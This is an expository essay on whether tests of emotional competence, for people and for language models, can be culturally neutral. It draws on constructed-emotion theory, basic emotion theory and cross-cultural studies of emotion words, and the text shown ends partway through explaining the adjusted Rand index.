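# Can emotional competence be tested in a culturally neutral way?

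## The question and the argument behind it

Emotional competence is skill in perceiving, understanding, expressing and managing emotion. Psychologists test it in people, and computer scientists now test it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Both kinds of test mark answers as right or wrong, which is a problem when people from different places disagree about the answer. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene in which your relatives gather after months apart and close female family members greet each other with cheek-to-cheek kisses. The question is how you feel when exchanging the kisses. Most of the Arabic, Hindi and Swahili speakers who labelled the scene chose happiness from a list of fourteen emotions, while most of the Chinese and Japanese speakers chose embarrassment.

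The question is whether anyone can write a culturally neutral test of emotional competence, meaning roughly one where a person's score depends on their skill rather than on which community taught them about emotion. On one test item, a Japanese woman who answers "embarrassment" is right by the Japanese answer sheet and wrong by the Arabic one, though she hasn't misread anything. In another item from the same collection, a guest brings a gift wrapped in black paper to a celebration of new beginnings. A reader who associates black with funerals will feel something that a reader who associates it with expensive shops will not.

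### Emotions, concepts, words and expressions

In everyday speech, people usually don't distinguish an emotion from the concept of it, the word for it and its expression. The argument about cultural neutrality depends on distinguishing these four things.

Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The ability model of emotional intelligence*, treat an emotion as an organised response that combines bodily changes, felt experience, thoughts and plans for action, with a strong element of evaluation throughout. Psychologists call the evaluation of an event an appraisal. Mortillaro and Schlegel (2023), in *Embracing the Emotion in Emotional Intelligence Measurement*, favour an account of anger in which a person judges that somebody has got in the way of a goal and that something can be done about it.

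An emotion concept is what a person knows about the usual causes, feelings, actions and consequences of a kind of emotion. Unlike the emotion itself, which is a passing episode, the concept lasts, and a person can use it without feeling any particular emotion, for example to work out why a neighbour has stopped speaking to them.

An emotion word is a label for such a concept in some language, but words and concepts do not match one to one. *CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) notes that Amharic has no exact term for "surprise", which does not mean that people in Ethiopia are never surprised. A dictionary may also pair two words whose concepts differ. The Japanese answers for the greeting scene included *hazukashisa*, which covers embarrassment, shyness and much of shame. The disagreement over the kisses may therefore come partly from the words offered and partly from differences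 in how people would feel.

An expression is what others can see or hear, such as a person's face, tone of voice, posture, and what they say or leave unsaid. It can differ from what the person feels, since people hide anger and fake cheerfulness. Much of this behavior follows display rules, the social norms about which emotions to show, to whom and how strongly.

People can also describe a feeling without naming an emotion, by its valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and its arousal (how activated or calm it is). In 1980 the psychologist James Russell proposed that emotions can be laid out on a plane with these two axes. Anger and fear are unpleasant and activated, while contentment and relief are pleasant and calm. Happiness counts as pleasant and activated. Dai and colleagues class embarrassment as unpleasant and calm, although blushing suggests it may not be calm. The two answers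 to the greeting scene differ at least in valence, since one is pleasant and the other unpleasant, so the disagreement is more than a choice between near-synonyms.

### Emotional competence as a mental ability

Psychologists call emotional competence "emotional intelligence" when they treat it as a mental ability that a test can measure. Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed the idea in 1990, and in 1997 they divided the ability into four areas. A rival approach uses questionnaires in which people describe their own emotional skills. Mayer and colleagues reject that method because people are poor judges of their own intelligence, including emotional intelligence. They prefer to set problems and count correct answers.

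Perceiving emotion, the most basic of the four abilities, starts with noticing one's own feelings and extends to reading other people's faces, voices and behaviour. Its harder skills include spotting a dishonest expression. In the model, this ability also includes expressing emotion accurately.

Using emotion means letting feelings assist thought. Someone who knows that a low mood suits detailed checking and a good mood suits coming up with ideas can plan the day's work around their mood.

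Understanding emotion includes knowing the names of emotions, their causes and consequences, and how one can change into another, as anger can into satisfaction. It also includes making sense of mixed feelings and predicting how a person will feel in future situations.

Managing emotion involves staying open to an unpleasant feeling when it is informative, judging whether a reaction is reasonable, and strengthening or weakening one's own and other people's feelings to reach a goal.

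These four areas are categories of problems and need not correspond to four separate mental abilities. Mayer and colleagues once expected that they would, but now accept that answers to their own test suggest one to three underlying abilities.

In their worked example, a woman wants to know whether a friend is sad. His mouth turns down, he moves slowly, he talks pessimistically about the future, and he has just lost a relationship with someone he loved. She translates his face into an emotion, recalls that loss can lead to sadness, and finds that the clues all suggest sadness. At each step she relies on what she has learned about what a downturned mouth means, what people feel after a loss, and how gloomily a man may talk to a friend before it means something. If those lessons differ from place to place, the sound conclusion may differ too. In 2016 Mayer and colleagues added culture to two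 parts of the model. Perceiving emotion now includes understanding how its display depends on context and culture, and understanding emotion now includes recognising cultural differences in how people evaluate emotions.

Researchers have since applied the model to machines. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) uses it as the basis for 480 test items in English and Chinese, testing skills that range from recognising a hidden emotion to responding with empathy in conversation.

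### The argument against a neutral test

The case against neutrality has five premises.

1. Emotion concepts and norms of expression vary between cultures.
2. People make their emotions, or at least identify them, with those concepts.
3. Emotional competence is skill with the concepts and norms in force around a person.
4. A test of competence needs a scoring key, the list of answers that count as right.
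5. Any scoring key adopts some community's concepts and norms.

The conclusion is that no test of emotional competence is neutral between cultures.

Cultural variation alone would not rule out a neutral test. Languages divide up colours differently, but an optician can still test colour vision in speakers of any language by checking their answers against the light. The premise that people need concepts to make or identify emotions is meant to rule out an equivalent check for emotions. It has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, which belongs to Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, the brain uses learned concepts to make emotions, so a test cannot measure an emotion independently of those concepts. In the weak version, emotions may arise without concepts, but people need concepts to tell which emotion they or others are having. The weak version is easier to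 defend and is nearly as serious a problem for neutral testing, since so many test questions ask people to identify an emotion.

With the premise about competence, the argument moves from a claim about emotions to a claim about skill. Table manners are similar, since whether a diner has good manners depends on the standards at that table. Mortillaro and Schlegel give the example of behaviour that violates a norm in one culture, and so tends to provoke anger there, but may be acceptable in another and provoke no emotion. A person who predicts anger is therefore correct only where the norm holds.

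An ability test needs right answers, because without them it would only collect opinions. In arithmetic, the right answers follow from the rules. For emotion, Mayer and colleagues define correct answers as those that authorities in the area identify, and they name three sources: reference works, panels of experts and, more controversially for some problems, agreement among the test-takers. All three depend on people who learned about emotion in a particular culture.

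Belay and colleagues asked people in six countries how they would feel if someone wore black to a wedding. The majority answer was sadness in the United States, anger in Ethiopia, and no particular emotion in the United Arab Emirates, Germany, India and Mexico. A test author who wants a single right answer has to choose one of these, and choosing the most common answer would favour four countries over the other two.

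### What would have to be false

The conclusion is about every possible test of emotional competence, so one culturally neutral test would refute it, and examples of biased tests can't prove it, however many there are.

A neutral test might still be possible if cultures vary but share a common core. When Belay and colleagues asked about the news of being accepted as a medical student, the majority answer was joy in five of the six countries and neutral in Germany. If enough situations produce agreement everywhere, a test author could use those and leave out weddings and kisses. The greeting scene doesn't show how rare such agreement is, because Dai and colleagues looked for scenes that divide cultures and discarded those that seemed likely to produce the same answer in every language.

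The argument would also fail if emotions can be identified without local concepts. Basic emotion theory holds that a small set of emotions, each with a typical expression, evolved and is common to all humans. If that is true, the tester would have something like the optician's light. Ratings of valence and arousal are a more modest substitute, and Mortillaro and Schlegel suggest asking for them where emotion labels cause problems, including those due to cultural differences. These ratings would not give the greeting scene a culturally neutral answer, because the communities disagree about whether the moment is pleasant.

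Emotional competence might be the ability to learn a stranger's emotional habits and predict what that stranger will feel next, which might transfer between cultures more easily than skill with local norms. Mortillaro and Schlegel describe a test format of this kind, in which test-takers study how a particular person reacts to events and then apply what they have learned to a new situation. The right answer follows from that person's pattern of reactions, so the test author does not have to decide how people in general ought to feel.

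Hardly anyone disputes that a test needs an answer key, but the key can come from one person. In another test that Mortillaro and Schlegel discuss, viewers watch a young woman talk about an event in her life and rate her emotions, and the score is the distance between their ratings and her own. This method needs no panel of experts, but it may still depend on culture, because she rated herself with concepts she had learned from other people.

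A key could also name the community it describes. "How would most women in Japan feel during this greeting?" has the same correct answer for every test-taker, much as a question about Japanese grammar does. Such a key records Japanese norms without making them the standard for everyone. The test may still not be neutral, since a test-taker from Japan has had a lifetime's practice with those norms.

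### What depends on the answer

For people, the issue arises whenever an employer, clinic or researcher uses a test from one country in another. Some of these tests are meant for the workplace, including Mortillaro and Schlegel's Geneva Emotional Competence Test. If the argument is sound, a migrant's low score may reflect poor skill or a different upbringing, and the employer cannot tell which from the score alone. National averages would be ambiguous in the same way. Mortillaro and Schlegel note that deliberate obstruction may be a reliable cue for anger in individualistic cultures but less reliable in collectivistic ones, where social conflict may have more serious consequences. A candidate from a collectivistic culture who picks a milder word could lose the mark because they know how people at home behave. Accepting the argument if it is unsound would also do harm, because a clinician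 might attribute a real difficulty to culture and miss a person who needs help.

The problem is harder for AI systems. Most people need to be competent in only one community or a few, but a language model offered worldwide has users from a great many. Belay and colleagues list customer service, healthcare and education among the settings where people use such models. Developers who train a model to score well on a single answer key may push it towards one community's norms in every conversation. A Japanese user who mentions the kisses with some discomfort might then receive congratulations on a happy reunion.

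## Emotion concepts in the theory of constructed emotion

Lisa Feldman Barrett developed the strong version of the premise that people make their emotions with learned concepts. She published an early form of the theory in 2006 and its most complete form in 2017. She starts from the brain's job of keeping the body alive and explains anger and fear as products of that job, whereas most research on emotion starts with a list of emotions and looks for the signs of each one.

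### How a brain makes an instance of anger

The brain regulates the body ahead of need, a process called allostasis, because waiting until the body ran short of water or glucose would often be too late. Lindquist (2026), in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, gives the example of blood pressure, which rises before a person stands up so that the brain still gets enough oxygen.

To regulate well, the brain has to work out what is happening from only the signals of the senses and inner organs. Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, describe this as reasoning from effects back to causes. A tight chest, for example, may come from exertion, illness or a coming argument. The brain narrows the possibilities by drawing on past events that resemble the present one.

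Things that look different can belong to the same concept if they serve the same purpose. People treat grasshoppers as food in some situations and as pests in others, because "food" groups things by their use. On this theory, emotion concepts also group events by purpose. A rude landlord and a jammed printer look nothing alike, but a person may treat both as obstacles to force out of the way. Each time, the brain builds a new version of the concept to fit the situation and the state of the body.

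That version is a set of predictions about what is causing the situation, what to do, what changes in heart and breathing the action will need, and how all this will feel. The brain checks these predictions against incoming signals and can use any mismatches, called prediction errors, to correct the predictions and learn for next time. If the predictions that remain come from past instances of anger, the whole event is an instance of anger.

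Suppose a woman's heart speeds up by the same amount on two days. On Monday, a colleague presents her work as his own. Her brain draws on earlier occasions when someone took what was hers, prepares her to interrupt, and speeds up her heart to support the effort. She experiences the pounding as part of anger. On Thursday night, she hears footsteps quicken behind her. Her brain draws on what she knows of danger and prepares her to run, and she experiences the same pounding as part of fear. Then a neighbour calls her name and holds out the glove she dropped. Her brain corrects its prediction of an attack, and she experiences her still-racing heart as part of relief.

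In Barrett's early version of the theory, pleasant or unpleasant feelings came first, and the mind turned them into emotions by categorising them. Barrett and Lida now hold that the plan for action comes first and the experience follows from it. This change removes one hope for neutral testing because, on their account, there is no earlier stage at which the woman has a raw emotion that her culture's concepts haven't yet shaped.

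### Why one emotion takes many forms

Instances of anger that share a purpose can differ physically. Barrett and Lida note that an angry person may shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and may even find the anger pleasant. Anger can also serve different purposes, such as removing an obstacle, punishing someone or feeling part of a group. Rats show similar variety in what scientists call fear. They freeze when they can't move around, but when a threat is certain and they can't escape it, they kick bedding at it or jump on it and bite.

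Barrett models emotion categories on Darwin's view of a species as a population of varied individuals with no ideal specimen. A summary of a population may describe none of its members. For example, the average American household had 2.53 people in 2020, but no actual household has that number. Barrett and Lida think the standard angry scowl is a summary of this kind, and they call such summaries stereotypes when people treat them as more diagnostic than they are.

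Brain imaging offers some support. In *Language and emotion concepts in the predictive brain*, Frye and Lindquist compare two studies that used similar methods to find the brain pattern for surprise but identified largely different regions.

Basic emotion theorists also expect variation. They think each emotion has a family of related expressions around a typical one, and they explain departures by context, self-control or display rules. So showing that anger varies doesn't decide between the theories, which differ on how much it varies and whether it has a fixed core. Barrett and Lida ask how much variation the opposing view can accept before it has to be given up. One could ask the same of their own theory, since a theory that allows anger to include shouting, weeping and laughter is hard to refute. But finding one bodily pattern in nearly all instances of anger everywhere, and in little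 else, would count heavily against it.

### Where the concepts come from

Lindquist calls emotions folk concepts, meaning everyday categories that divide up mental life differently in different places. Caregivers and others teach children these categories, partly through words. A child who hears "angry" applied to a slammed door and to a cold silence has a reason to group the two. Barrett and Lida cite experiments in which children learned new emotional meanings for facial movements in as little as twelve minutes. Children who learn a culture's emotion concepts later pass them on to their own children through what they say and do.

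Anger is Lindquist's main example. In the United States and similar societies, the concept of anger includes blocked goals, broken norms and violated autonomy, and it leads people to expect self-assertion and punishment. In Japan, it involves a breach of harmony between people and a wish to mend the relationship and see the other side. Researchers have linked anger to signs of inflammation in the United States but not in Japan. Lindquist suggests that the body prepares for injury only where anger tends to lead to confrontation, but this is a conjecture, and the two countries differ in many other ways that could affect inflammation. Even without the physiological evidence, a test item about what an angry man will do next could have different answers in the United States and Japan.

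The theory allows for similarities in emotion across cultures. Lindquist expects some emotion concepts to appear in many cultures because group life keeps producing similar situations. Valence and arousal may come from prediction itself, with pleasant feelings when the brain's model fits the surroundings and unpleasant ones when it fits badly. Fieldwork is therefore needed to establish how much cultures differ, and someone who accepts the theory could still find that many test items have the same answer everywhere.

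The role of words is less certain. van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger (2025), in *Basic emotions or constructed emotions*, describe an experiment in which American adults learned three emotion categories that have names in Japan, Thailand or Germany but not in the United States. Hearing a name for each category didn't help them. This counts against the claim that people learn emotion concepts mainly through words. Concepts could still play a role, and the result suggests that adults can acquire foreign ones.

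### Naming, perceiving and having an emotion

Discussions of the theory often conflate three claims: that concepts shape what people call an emotion, that they shape what people perceive in others, and that they make an emotion what it is. Each claim rests on different evidence and has different implications for tests of emotional competence.

Few would deny that concepts affect how people name emotions, since people can't answer "embarrassment" if they have no such category. If concepts affected only naming, good translation could still make the test culturally neutral. Arabic and Japanese speakers would detect the same state in the greeting scene and only report it differently, so the test author could replace the emotion words with descriptions.

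As evidence that emotion concepts affect perception, Frye and Lindquist cite a study of patients with semantic dementia, a disease that erodes knowledge of concepts. The patients sorted photographs of emotional faces into piles without having to name anything. They made three piles, for pleasant, unpleasant and neutral faces, whereas healthy people made six or more. Without the concepts, the patients apparently no longer distinguished anger from sadness. The study isn't conclusive, because dementia may impair other abilities that sorting requires. It also suggests that people can tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones without concepts as specific as anger and sadness.

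The evidence that concepts make emotions what they are is more indirect. In a 2008 experiment, people who already felt bad became more averse to risk when the word "fear" was available to them, but not when the word was "anger". Patients with damage to the temporal pole, a region involved in concepts, reported fewer episodes of anger, sadness and joy than other people. They may have had fewer episodes or stopped recognising them. In parents' records of children's first five years, children who used more emotion words moved between emotions in a more orderly way, but that is a correlation. All three findings suggest that concepts influence emotional life, but none shows that an episode of fear requires the concept of fear.

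The argument against a neutral test rests on the claim that people use concepts to perceive emotions in others. If people need a concept of anger to tell that a neighbour is angry and not sad, and that concept differs between places, then two equally attentive observers may give different answers, whether or not the neighbour's anger itself consists of concepts.

The strong version adds only that there is no emotion independent of concepts against which to check the two answers. The weaker version is that such an emotion may exist, but nobody can measure it yet. van Heijst and colleagues, who see merit in both camps, report that researchers have found no distinctive pattern of involuntary bodily activity for anger as a whole, only for subtypes such as anger in self-defence. The weaker version has less force against a question such as whether the neighbour will accept an apology, because the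 tester can watch what the neighbour does.

Even the strong version allows for right answers. Barrett and Lida say that emotions are real but exist in the relations between brains, bodies and the surrounding world, and they reject the view that anything goes. If the neighbour's brain has made an instance of anger, an observer who calls him sad is mistaken. The neighbour, or his brain, would determine the right answer, not a panel of experts.

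### The rival accounts

The best evidence for basic emotion theory comes from infants and other primates that haven't learned any culture's concepts. Van Heijst and colleagues describe a study in which human infants and eleven other primate species made similar faces at sweet and bitter tastes. Great apes have a play face that resembles human laughter, and their expressions of fear overlap with human ones. In another experiment, adults saw a happy or angry face for 30 milliseconds before a neutral face replaced it. They weren't aware of the emotional face, but their own facial muscles responded to it.

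These findings make it hard to believe that culture builds emotional life from nothing, but they address only part of what the theory claims. A grimace at a bitter taste is quite different from disgust at a betrayal, and researchers have not found clear facial expressions of anger, surprise or sadness in great apes. In *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life*, Han and Adolphs (2024) collected ratings of about 150 stories, 1,000 videos and more than 10,000 everyday experiences. The reported experiences blended into one another and did not form clear clusters that would match basic kinds of emotion. A basic emotion theorist could reply that the kinds exist in the body's reactions and that reports blur them. If so, a test author could draw on a core of emotions shared across cultures, but that core would cover fear better than embarrassment over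 a kiss.

Appraisal theories give concepts a smaller role. In the causal versions, judgements about goals and obstacles produce anger, and a person can make those judgements without a concept of anger. Barrett and Lida accept appraisals only as descriptions of how a situation feels, and deny that appraisals cause the emotion. Even if the causal theorists are right, culture still affects the judgements, because communities disagree about what counts as an insult or an obstruction. A tester could avoid emotion words by asking "Did she think it was unfair?", but would still need to know the local idea of fairness.

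A theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls also starts without emotion concepts. It treats emotions as states that are produced by rewards and punishers and that set goals for action. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* contrasts it with Barrett's theory and argues that Barrett puts too much weight on sensing the body's internal state.

van Heijst and colleagues tried to make peace between the two main camps by giving each its own subject. They define an emotion as a regulatory response of the body that promotes survival, and a feeling as the mental representation of that response. Basic emotion theory would then explain how emotions evolved, while Barrett's theory would explain how feelings arise. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, refused the offer. They wrote that dividing emotion into objective bodily states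 and subjective feelings misrepresents their theory, and that the two theories rest on incompatible assumptions and call for different methods of evaluation.

van Heijst, Ploeger and Kret (2025), in *Beyond right and wrong*, answered that the theories can still complement each other. People smile with many different feelings, they point out, yet drawing back the lips seems to appease others in aggressive encounters across primate species, including humans. The example shows that a movement can have a steady function without a steady feeling. It doesn't meet Barrett and colleagues' main objection, since on their theory the regulation of the body and the making of the feeling are a single process.

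This dispute matters less for testing than its tone suggests, because on either view a person who picks "anger" from a list is using a learned concept. Barrett and colleagues hold that concepts make both emotions and feelings. Under the proposed division, concepts make only feelings, but most test items are about what somebody feels.

### Whether the individual brain is the right place to look

In *The relational ground of emotion*, Yardımcı (2026) criticizes the theory's account of culture. The paper reviews 57 studies of small-scale African communities in light of Ubuntu, a philosophy with the maxim that a person is a person through other persons. Yardımcı accepts that emotions are constructed but denies that the individual brain constructs them, arguing instead that individuals and their emotions derive from a network of relationships.

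Barrett and Lida had replied to an earlier critic who called the theory "radically individualist". They said that people make meaning among interdependent brains, and that the theory can handle communities where emotions are transactions between people. This partly answers the criticism, but Yardımcı would say that a set of connected brains is still a set of individuals.

It's hard to think of an observation that would show whether the network or the brain comes first. Yardımcı also judged the theories partly by how well they model collective emotion and spiritual life, which put theories of individual minds at a disadvantage from the start. But the criticism also raises a practical problem that doesn't depend on the metaphysics. Yardımcı describes funerals and purification rituals through which a community manages grief together, while an ability test scores each person on managing emotion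 alone. Someone who relies on a mourning ceremony, and knows how to take part in one, may have no way to show that on the test.

### Emotional skill and the migrant

In Lindquist's account, emotion experts have a precise set of their culture's emotion concepts and use them well, so their predictions tend to come true. Psychologists measure this precision by checking how specifically people describe their own feelings. A person who distinguishes disappointment from resentment scores higher than one who reports feeling bad in both cases. Frye and Lindquist link this precision to better mental health and resilience. Researchers still dispute whether such measures belong together. *Emotion Differentiation and Youth Mental Health* notes that some combine them into a single "emotional expertise", while others find them largely redundant for predicting adults' mental health.

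Precision and fit with one's culture usually come together because most people live where they learned their concepts, but migration separates them. For example, a teacher from Osaka might be the person her colleagues bring their quarrels to, because she can tell who is hurt and what will help. She then takes a job in Chicago and angers a colleague by booking his classroom. If Lindquist's contrast holds for these two people, she will expect him to want the relationship repaired, so she will apologise at length and bring a small gift, but he will want to know when he can have the room back.

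Her concepts are as precise as they were in Osaka, but they now produce poor predictions. She would score low on a test with an American scoring key. That score might forecast her first months in Chicago quite well, but it would be a poor measure of the competence she brought with her. On this theory, competence resembles fluency in a language, which nobody can assess without choosing the language. The theory also suggests that the ability to learn from prediction errors might carry over between cultures. The colleague's puzzled face signals such an error, and some newcomers will learn from it faster than others, so two migrants with the same low score on arrival could differ widely in competence a year later.

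*Feeling 'Right' When You Feel Accepted* (Jasini, De Leersnyder and Mesquita, 2018) measures the fit between a pupil's emotions and those of majority pupils. The pupil recalls an interaction at school and rates twelve emotions, such as pride, anger and guilt, from 1 to 5. The researchers correlate these ratings with majority pupils' average ratings for good interactions if the pupil's felt good, or for bad ones if it felt bad. A correlation near 1 means that the relative strengths of the pupil's emotions closely match the majority's. The correlation ignores overall strength, so a pupil who feels everything a little less can still fit perfectly.

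Patterns of emotion show differences that a single emotion word would miss. In an example from *Feeling right is feeling good*, a European American student who receives applause feels pride, while a Belgian student feels pride with some embarrassment. The same paper reports that members of minorities consistently fit the majority's pattern less well than majority members do. Lindquist adds that immigrants' well-being improves once they have learned the emotional predictions of the host culture, as one would expect from the theory.

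Fit is an awkward measure of skill, however. Şencan, Mesquita and Hoemann (2025), in *Cultural fit in emotion versus language*, had Dutch-speaking Belgians and Turkish migrants in Belgium describe emotional situations and rate their feelings. People whose ratings fitted the Belgian pattern did not reliably choose words that fitted it too. Jasini and colleagues found that fit also depends on how other people behave. They followed minority pupils in Belgian schools, most of them born in Belgium, for seven days and analysed the diaries of 91. In pleasant interactions with majority members, pupils fitted the majority pattern better when they felt accepted. In unpleasant interactions, they fitted it better when they felt excluded, apparently because exclusion made them angry and frustrated, and majority pupils generally feel more of both emotions.

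## How emotion concepts differ between languages and communities

The argument against a neutral test begins with the premise that emotion concepts vary between cultures, which they can do in at least four ways. One language may have an emotion word that another lacks. Two languages may divide the same range of feelings at different points. Speakers may associate different causes and actions with words that dictionaries treat as equivalent. And communities may disagree about what an emotion is, for example whether it is mainly a private feeling or something that happens in the world. Any one of these differences would make the premise true, but some matter more for testing. A missing word may only require a longer question, while a disagreement about what an emotion is could affect every question on the test.

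### A word that English lacks

The word *fago*, from the Micronesian atoll of Ifaluk, where the anthropologist Catherine Lutz studied the language of emotion, is a well-known example of an emotion word with no English equivalent. *Universality Versus Cultural Specificity of Three Emotion Domains* (Shao, Doucet and Caruso, 2014) describes it as a blend of compassion, love and sadness. The University of Geneva's *Emotions of the World, a World of Emotions* translates it as "sad love". People feel *fago* when someone dear to them is vulnerable or suffering, especially someone weaker or of lower rank.

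Suppose a test describes a woman whose younger brother has fallen ill far from home, and offers "compassion", "love" and "sadness" as separate answers. An Ifaluk speaker may know exactly what she feels, as a single emotion that includes all three, but still has to pick one. If most Ifaluk speakers picked sadness and most English speakers picked compassion, the two groups would seem to disagree about what the woman feels, though the difference might only be due to a list of answers that suits English better.

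An English reader can still understand *fago* from a two-sentence description, and has probably felt something like it at a sickbed. But English speakers don't habitually group such occasions together or expect other people to recognise the group.

### Shame in Chinese and English

Researchers have identified 113 shame-related concepts in Chinese, four in English and one in Indonesian, according to Shao and colleagues, who infer that people in China notice shame more often and can discuss it with greater nuance.

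The figures come from studies that used different counting methods. In *Social-functional Characteristics of Chinese Terms Translated as "Shame" or "Guilt"*, Liu and Giner-Sorolla (2023) point out that the Chinese list was drawn from a dictionary and from native speakers, and that it included terms merely associated with shame, as well as many proverbs and figures of speech. An English list compiled in that way would include "humiliation", "mortification" and "egg on your face", and would have more than four entries. *Guilt, Shame and Embarrassment* cites an earlier count of more than 150 Chinese words, but that count also covered guilt and embarrassment. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how finely Chinese speakers divide shame.

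Liu and Giner-Sorolla compared eight Chinese terms that dictionaries translate as "shame" or "guilt" and that people often use on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Forty Chinese students in England recalled or imagined a situation for each term, then rated how intense the feeling was, whether it arose in public, and how close they were to the other people involved.

Some terms matched their dictionary translations. *Xiu chi* was intense and followed serious moral failings, much like "shame" in its strong sense. *Nei jiu* and *kui jiu* usually arose in private, concerned family or close friends, and made people want to repair the damage, much like "guilt". But *can kui* and *xiu kui*, which dictionaries translate as "ashamed", grouped with the words for guilt. One student associated *can kui* with playing video games while seeing classmates work hard. "Ashamed" sounds too strong for that feeling,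 and "guilty" suggests that the student has wronged somebody. People most often responded to *can kui* by trying to improve themselves.

The researchers then wrote a scenario to fit each term and asked 85 Chinese and 83 British participants how the person in it would feel. Chinese participants rated the scenario's own term above the others only for *bu hao yi si*, a mild word close to "embarrassment", which suggests that the eight terms don't have sharp boundaries. They did make a broader distinction, using the shame-like terms more for one group of scenarios and the guilt-like terms more for the other. British participants rated "guilt" highest for the *nei jiu* and *kui jiu* scenarios, as expected from the translations. For *diu lian*, literally "losing face", they preferred "embarrassment" to "shame".

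The broad division between shame and guilt is fairly similar in English and Chinese, but the finer distinctions differ more. Chinese speakers don't apply those finer distinctions strictly, so a question that depended on the difference between *can kui* and *xiu kui* might get different answers within Beijing as well as between Beijing and London. Even the number of broad groups is uncertain. *Understanding Shame and Guilt in Chinese Culture* reports three studies of Mandarin speakers' memories in which three clusters of terms fitted better than two.

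### Anger in Japan and the United States

The everyday English and Japanese words for anger translate easily, but they may carry different expectations. Lindquist, for example, contrasts American self-assertion with the Japanese wish to mend the relationship.

Other evidence for this contrast is indirect. *What We Can Learn About Emotion by Talking With the Hadza* (Hoemann, Gendron and colleagues, 2023) cites a 1988 comparison in which Japanese students differed from American and European students in what triggered their emotions, how other people were involved and what they themselves said. That comparison covered emotional events in general, so it can't show that the concept of anger differs, and students may not be typical of their countries.

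Some of these differences may lie in norms about how to act on an emotion rather than in the concept of the emotion. A Japanese office worker may share an American's concept of anger, that somebody has wronged her, and differ only in her view of what a decent person does next. The wish to mend the relationship would then be a norm for angry people rather than part of what anger is. Barrett's theory leaves little room for this distinction because it includes a plan for action in the emotion concept, but a basic emotion theorist would insist on it.

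The premise covers both concepts and norms, so it holds whether the concepts differ or only the norms do. The distinction matters more to someone writing a test. If only the norms differ, people in Tokyo and Chicago should agree that a slighted worker is angry, so the test writer can keep the question about what she feels and drop the one about what she will do.

### How the Hadza and Americans describe events

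The Hadza are hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. In 2016 Hoemann, Barrett and colleagues interviewed 94 Hadza adults in their own language. They analysed 82 of the interviews and left out the other twelve because they contained too little narrative. A Hadza interviewer and an English-speaking one together asked each person to describe a recent event that had felt pleasant or unpleasant, then asked where it happened, who was there, what the person felt in their body, and what they thought and did.

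The researchers compared the Hadza accounts with interviews from 1999 and 2000 with 41 students and residents of North Carolina. They first counted the features that psychologists usually look for in emotional events, such as judgements about who was responsible. Some of these features were rare in the Hadza accounts, and the counts missed much of what people were saying, so the researchers read the transcripts repeatedly and identified recurring themes.

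Hadza speakers said more about their bodies than American speakers did when describing emotional events. *How Culture Shapes the Stories We Tell About Our Emotions*, in Behavioral Scientist, describes a Hadza woman whose employer refused to pay her. She spoke of her racing heart and pounding head, and said it was like having your hands cut. An American woman in a conflict at work spoke of her anger, her sense of being unworthy and the other person's abuse of power.

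Hadza speakers also tied their feelings closely to particular situations. When explaining why they ran from an elephant, they cited the danger more than their fear. The researchers asked each person about a time when they had felt even better or worse, expecting to hear about births and deaths. Most people said there was no such time, and a few described a similar event, such as finding sweeter honey. The Americans readily compared an event with others like it when asked. One man ranked an accusation of sexual harassment just below learning that his fiancée had married someone else. Hoemann and colleagues infer that Hadza emotion categories centre on a situation or goal, whereas American ones centre on a feeling that can recur in very different situations.

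The Hadza also talked more about other people in their accounts than the Americans did. A man who had killed his first impala attributed it to luck and was glad that his children would have enough to eat. An American who had won a basketball game for his team recalled the praise and the newspaper article about him.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the two groups answered different questions. Interviewers asked the Americans about times when they had felt valued, offended or humiliated, which encourages people to talk about themselves. They asked the Hadza for a recent pleasant event, for instance, and a person can answer that by mentioning honey. Hoemann and colleagues accept that the questions probably influenced the answers. They reply that the Hadza gave similar accounts even when asked for a more intense event, and that other researchers have found comparable contrasts in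 Chinese, Turkish and Surinamese accounts. They offer their themes as a source of hypotheses and acknowledge that another team might have identified different themes.

The Hadza also talked about being scared and happy, so they have the idea of an inner feeling, but they emphasized it less. How people describe an event may differ from how they experienced it.

Lutz made a bolder claim about Ifaluk, that emotions there are not centered on subjective feeling. Hoemann and colleagues doubt part of her evidence. When Lutz asked islanders to explain the word *song* ("justified anger"), they described situations in which someone has done something to you. But people often define a word by giving examples, and that doesn't show that they ignore the feeling.

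A study of adults and children in five cultures, which Hoemann and colleagues also cite, more firmly supports the idea that communities classify emotions differently. Adults in all five separated bodily sensations from thoughts. In some cultures they grouped emotions with the mind and in others with the body, while Americans put them in a separate category.

Such differences can disappear when researchers supply the answers. In another study that Hoemann and colleagues describe, Chinese participants reported more bodily symptoms of depression than European Canadians did when they spoke freely, but not when they filled in a checklist. A multiple-choice test may therefore make two groups look more alike than they are, while an open question may make them look more different. An examiner who asks what a man in the bush is feeling and expects "fear" may mark "there is an elephant" wrong, even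 though the person who gave that answer understands the man's predicament.

### Comparing 2,474 languages

Individual cases can't show how common such differences are. *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) examines the vocabularies of 2,474 languages for patterns of colexification, the use of one word for two meanings. Russian *ruka*, for example, means both "hand" and "arm". Languages often colexify meanings that speakers regard as similar, so they are more likely to have one word for water and the sea than for water and the sun.

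Persian has a word that means both grief and regret, while a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one that means both grief and anxiety. Persian speakers may therefore think of grief as closer to regret, and speakers of the Dargwa dialect may think of it as closer to anxiety.

The researchers drew a network of 24 emotion concepts, such as anger, pity and love, for each of 20 language families. They linked two concepts if languages in the family used one word for both, and made the link stronger if more languages did so. An algorithm then divided each network into clusters of closely linked concepts.

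To compare the clusters of two families, the researchers used a measure called the adjusted Rand index. It starts from every possible pair of concepts, such as anger and envy. The two families agree on a pair if both put it in one cluster or both split it between clusters. The index corrects this agreement for chance:

index = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (maximum agreement − chance agreement)

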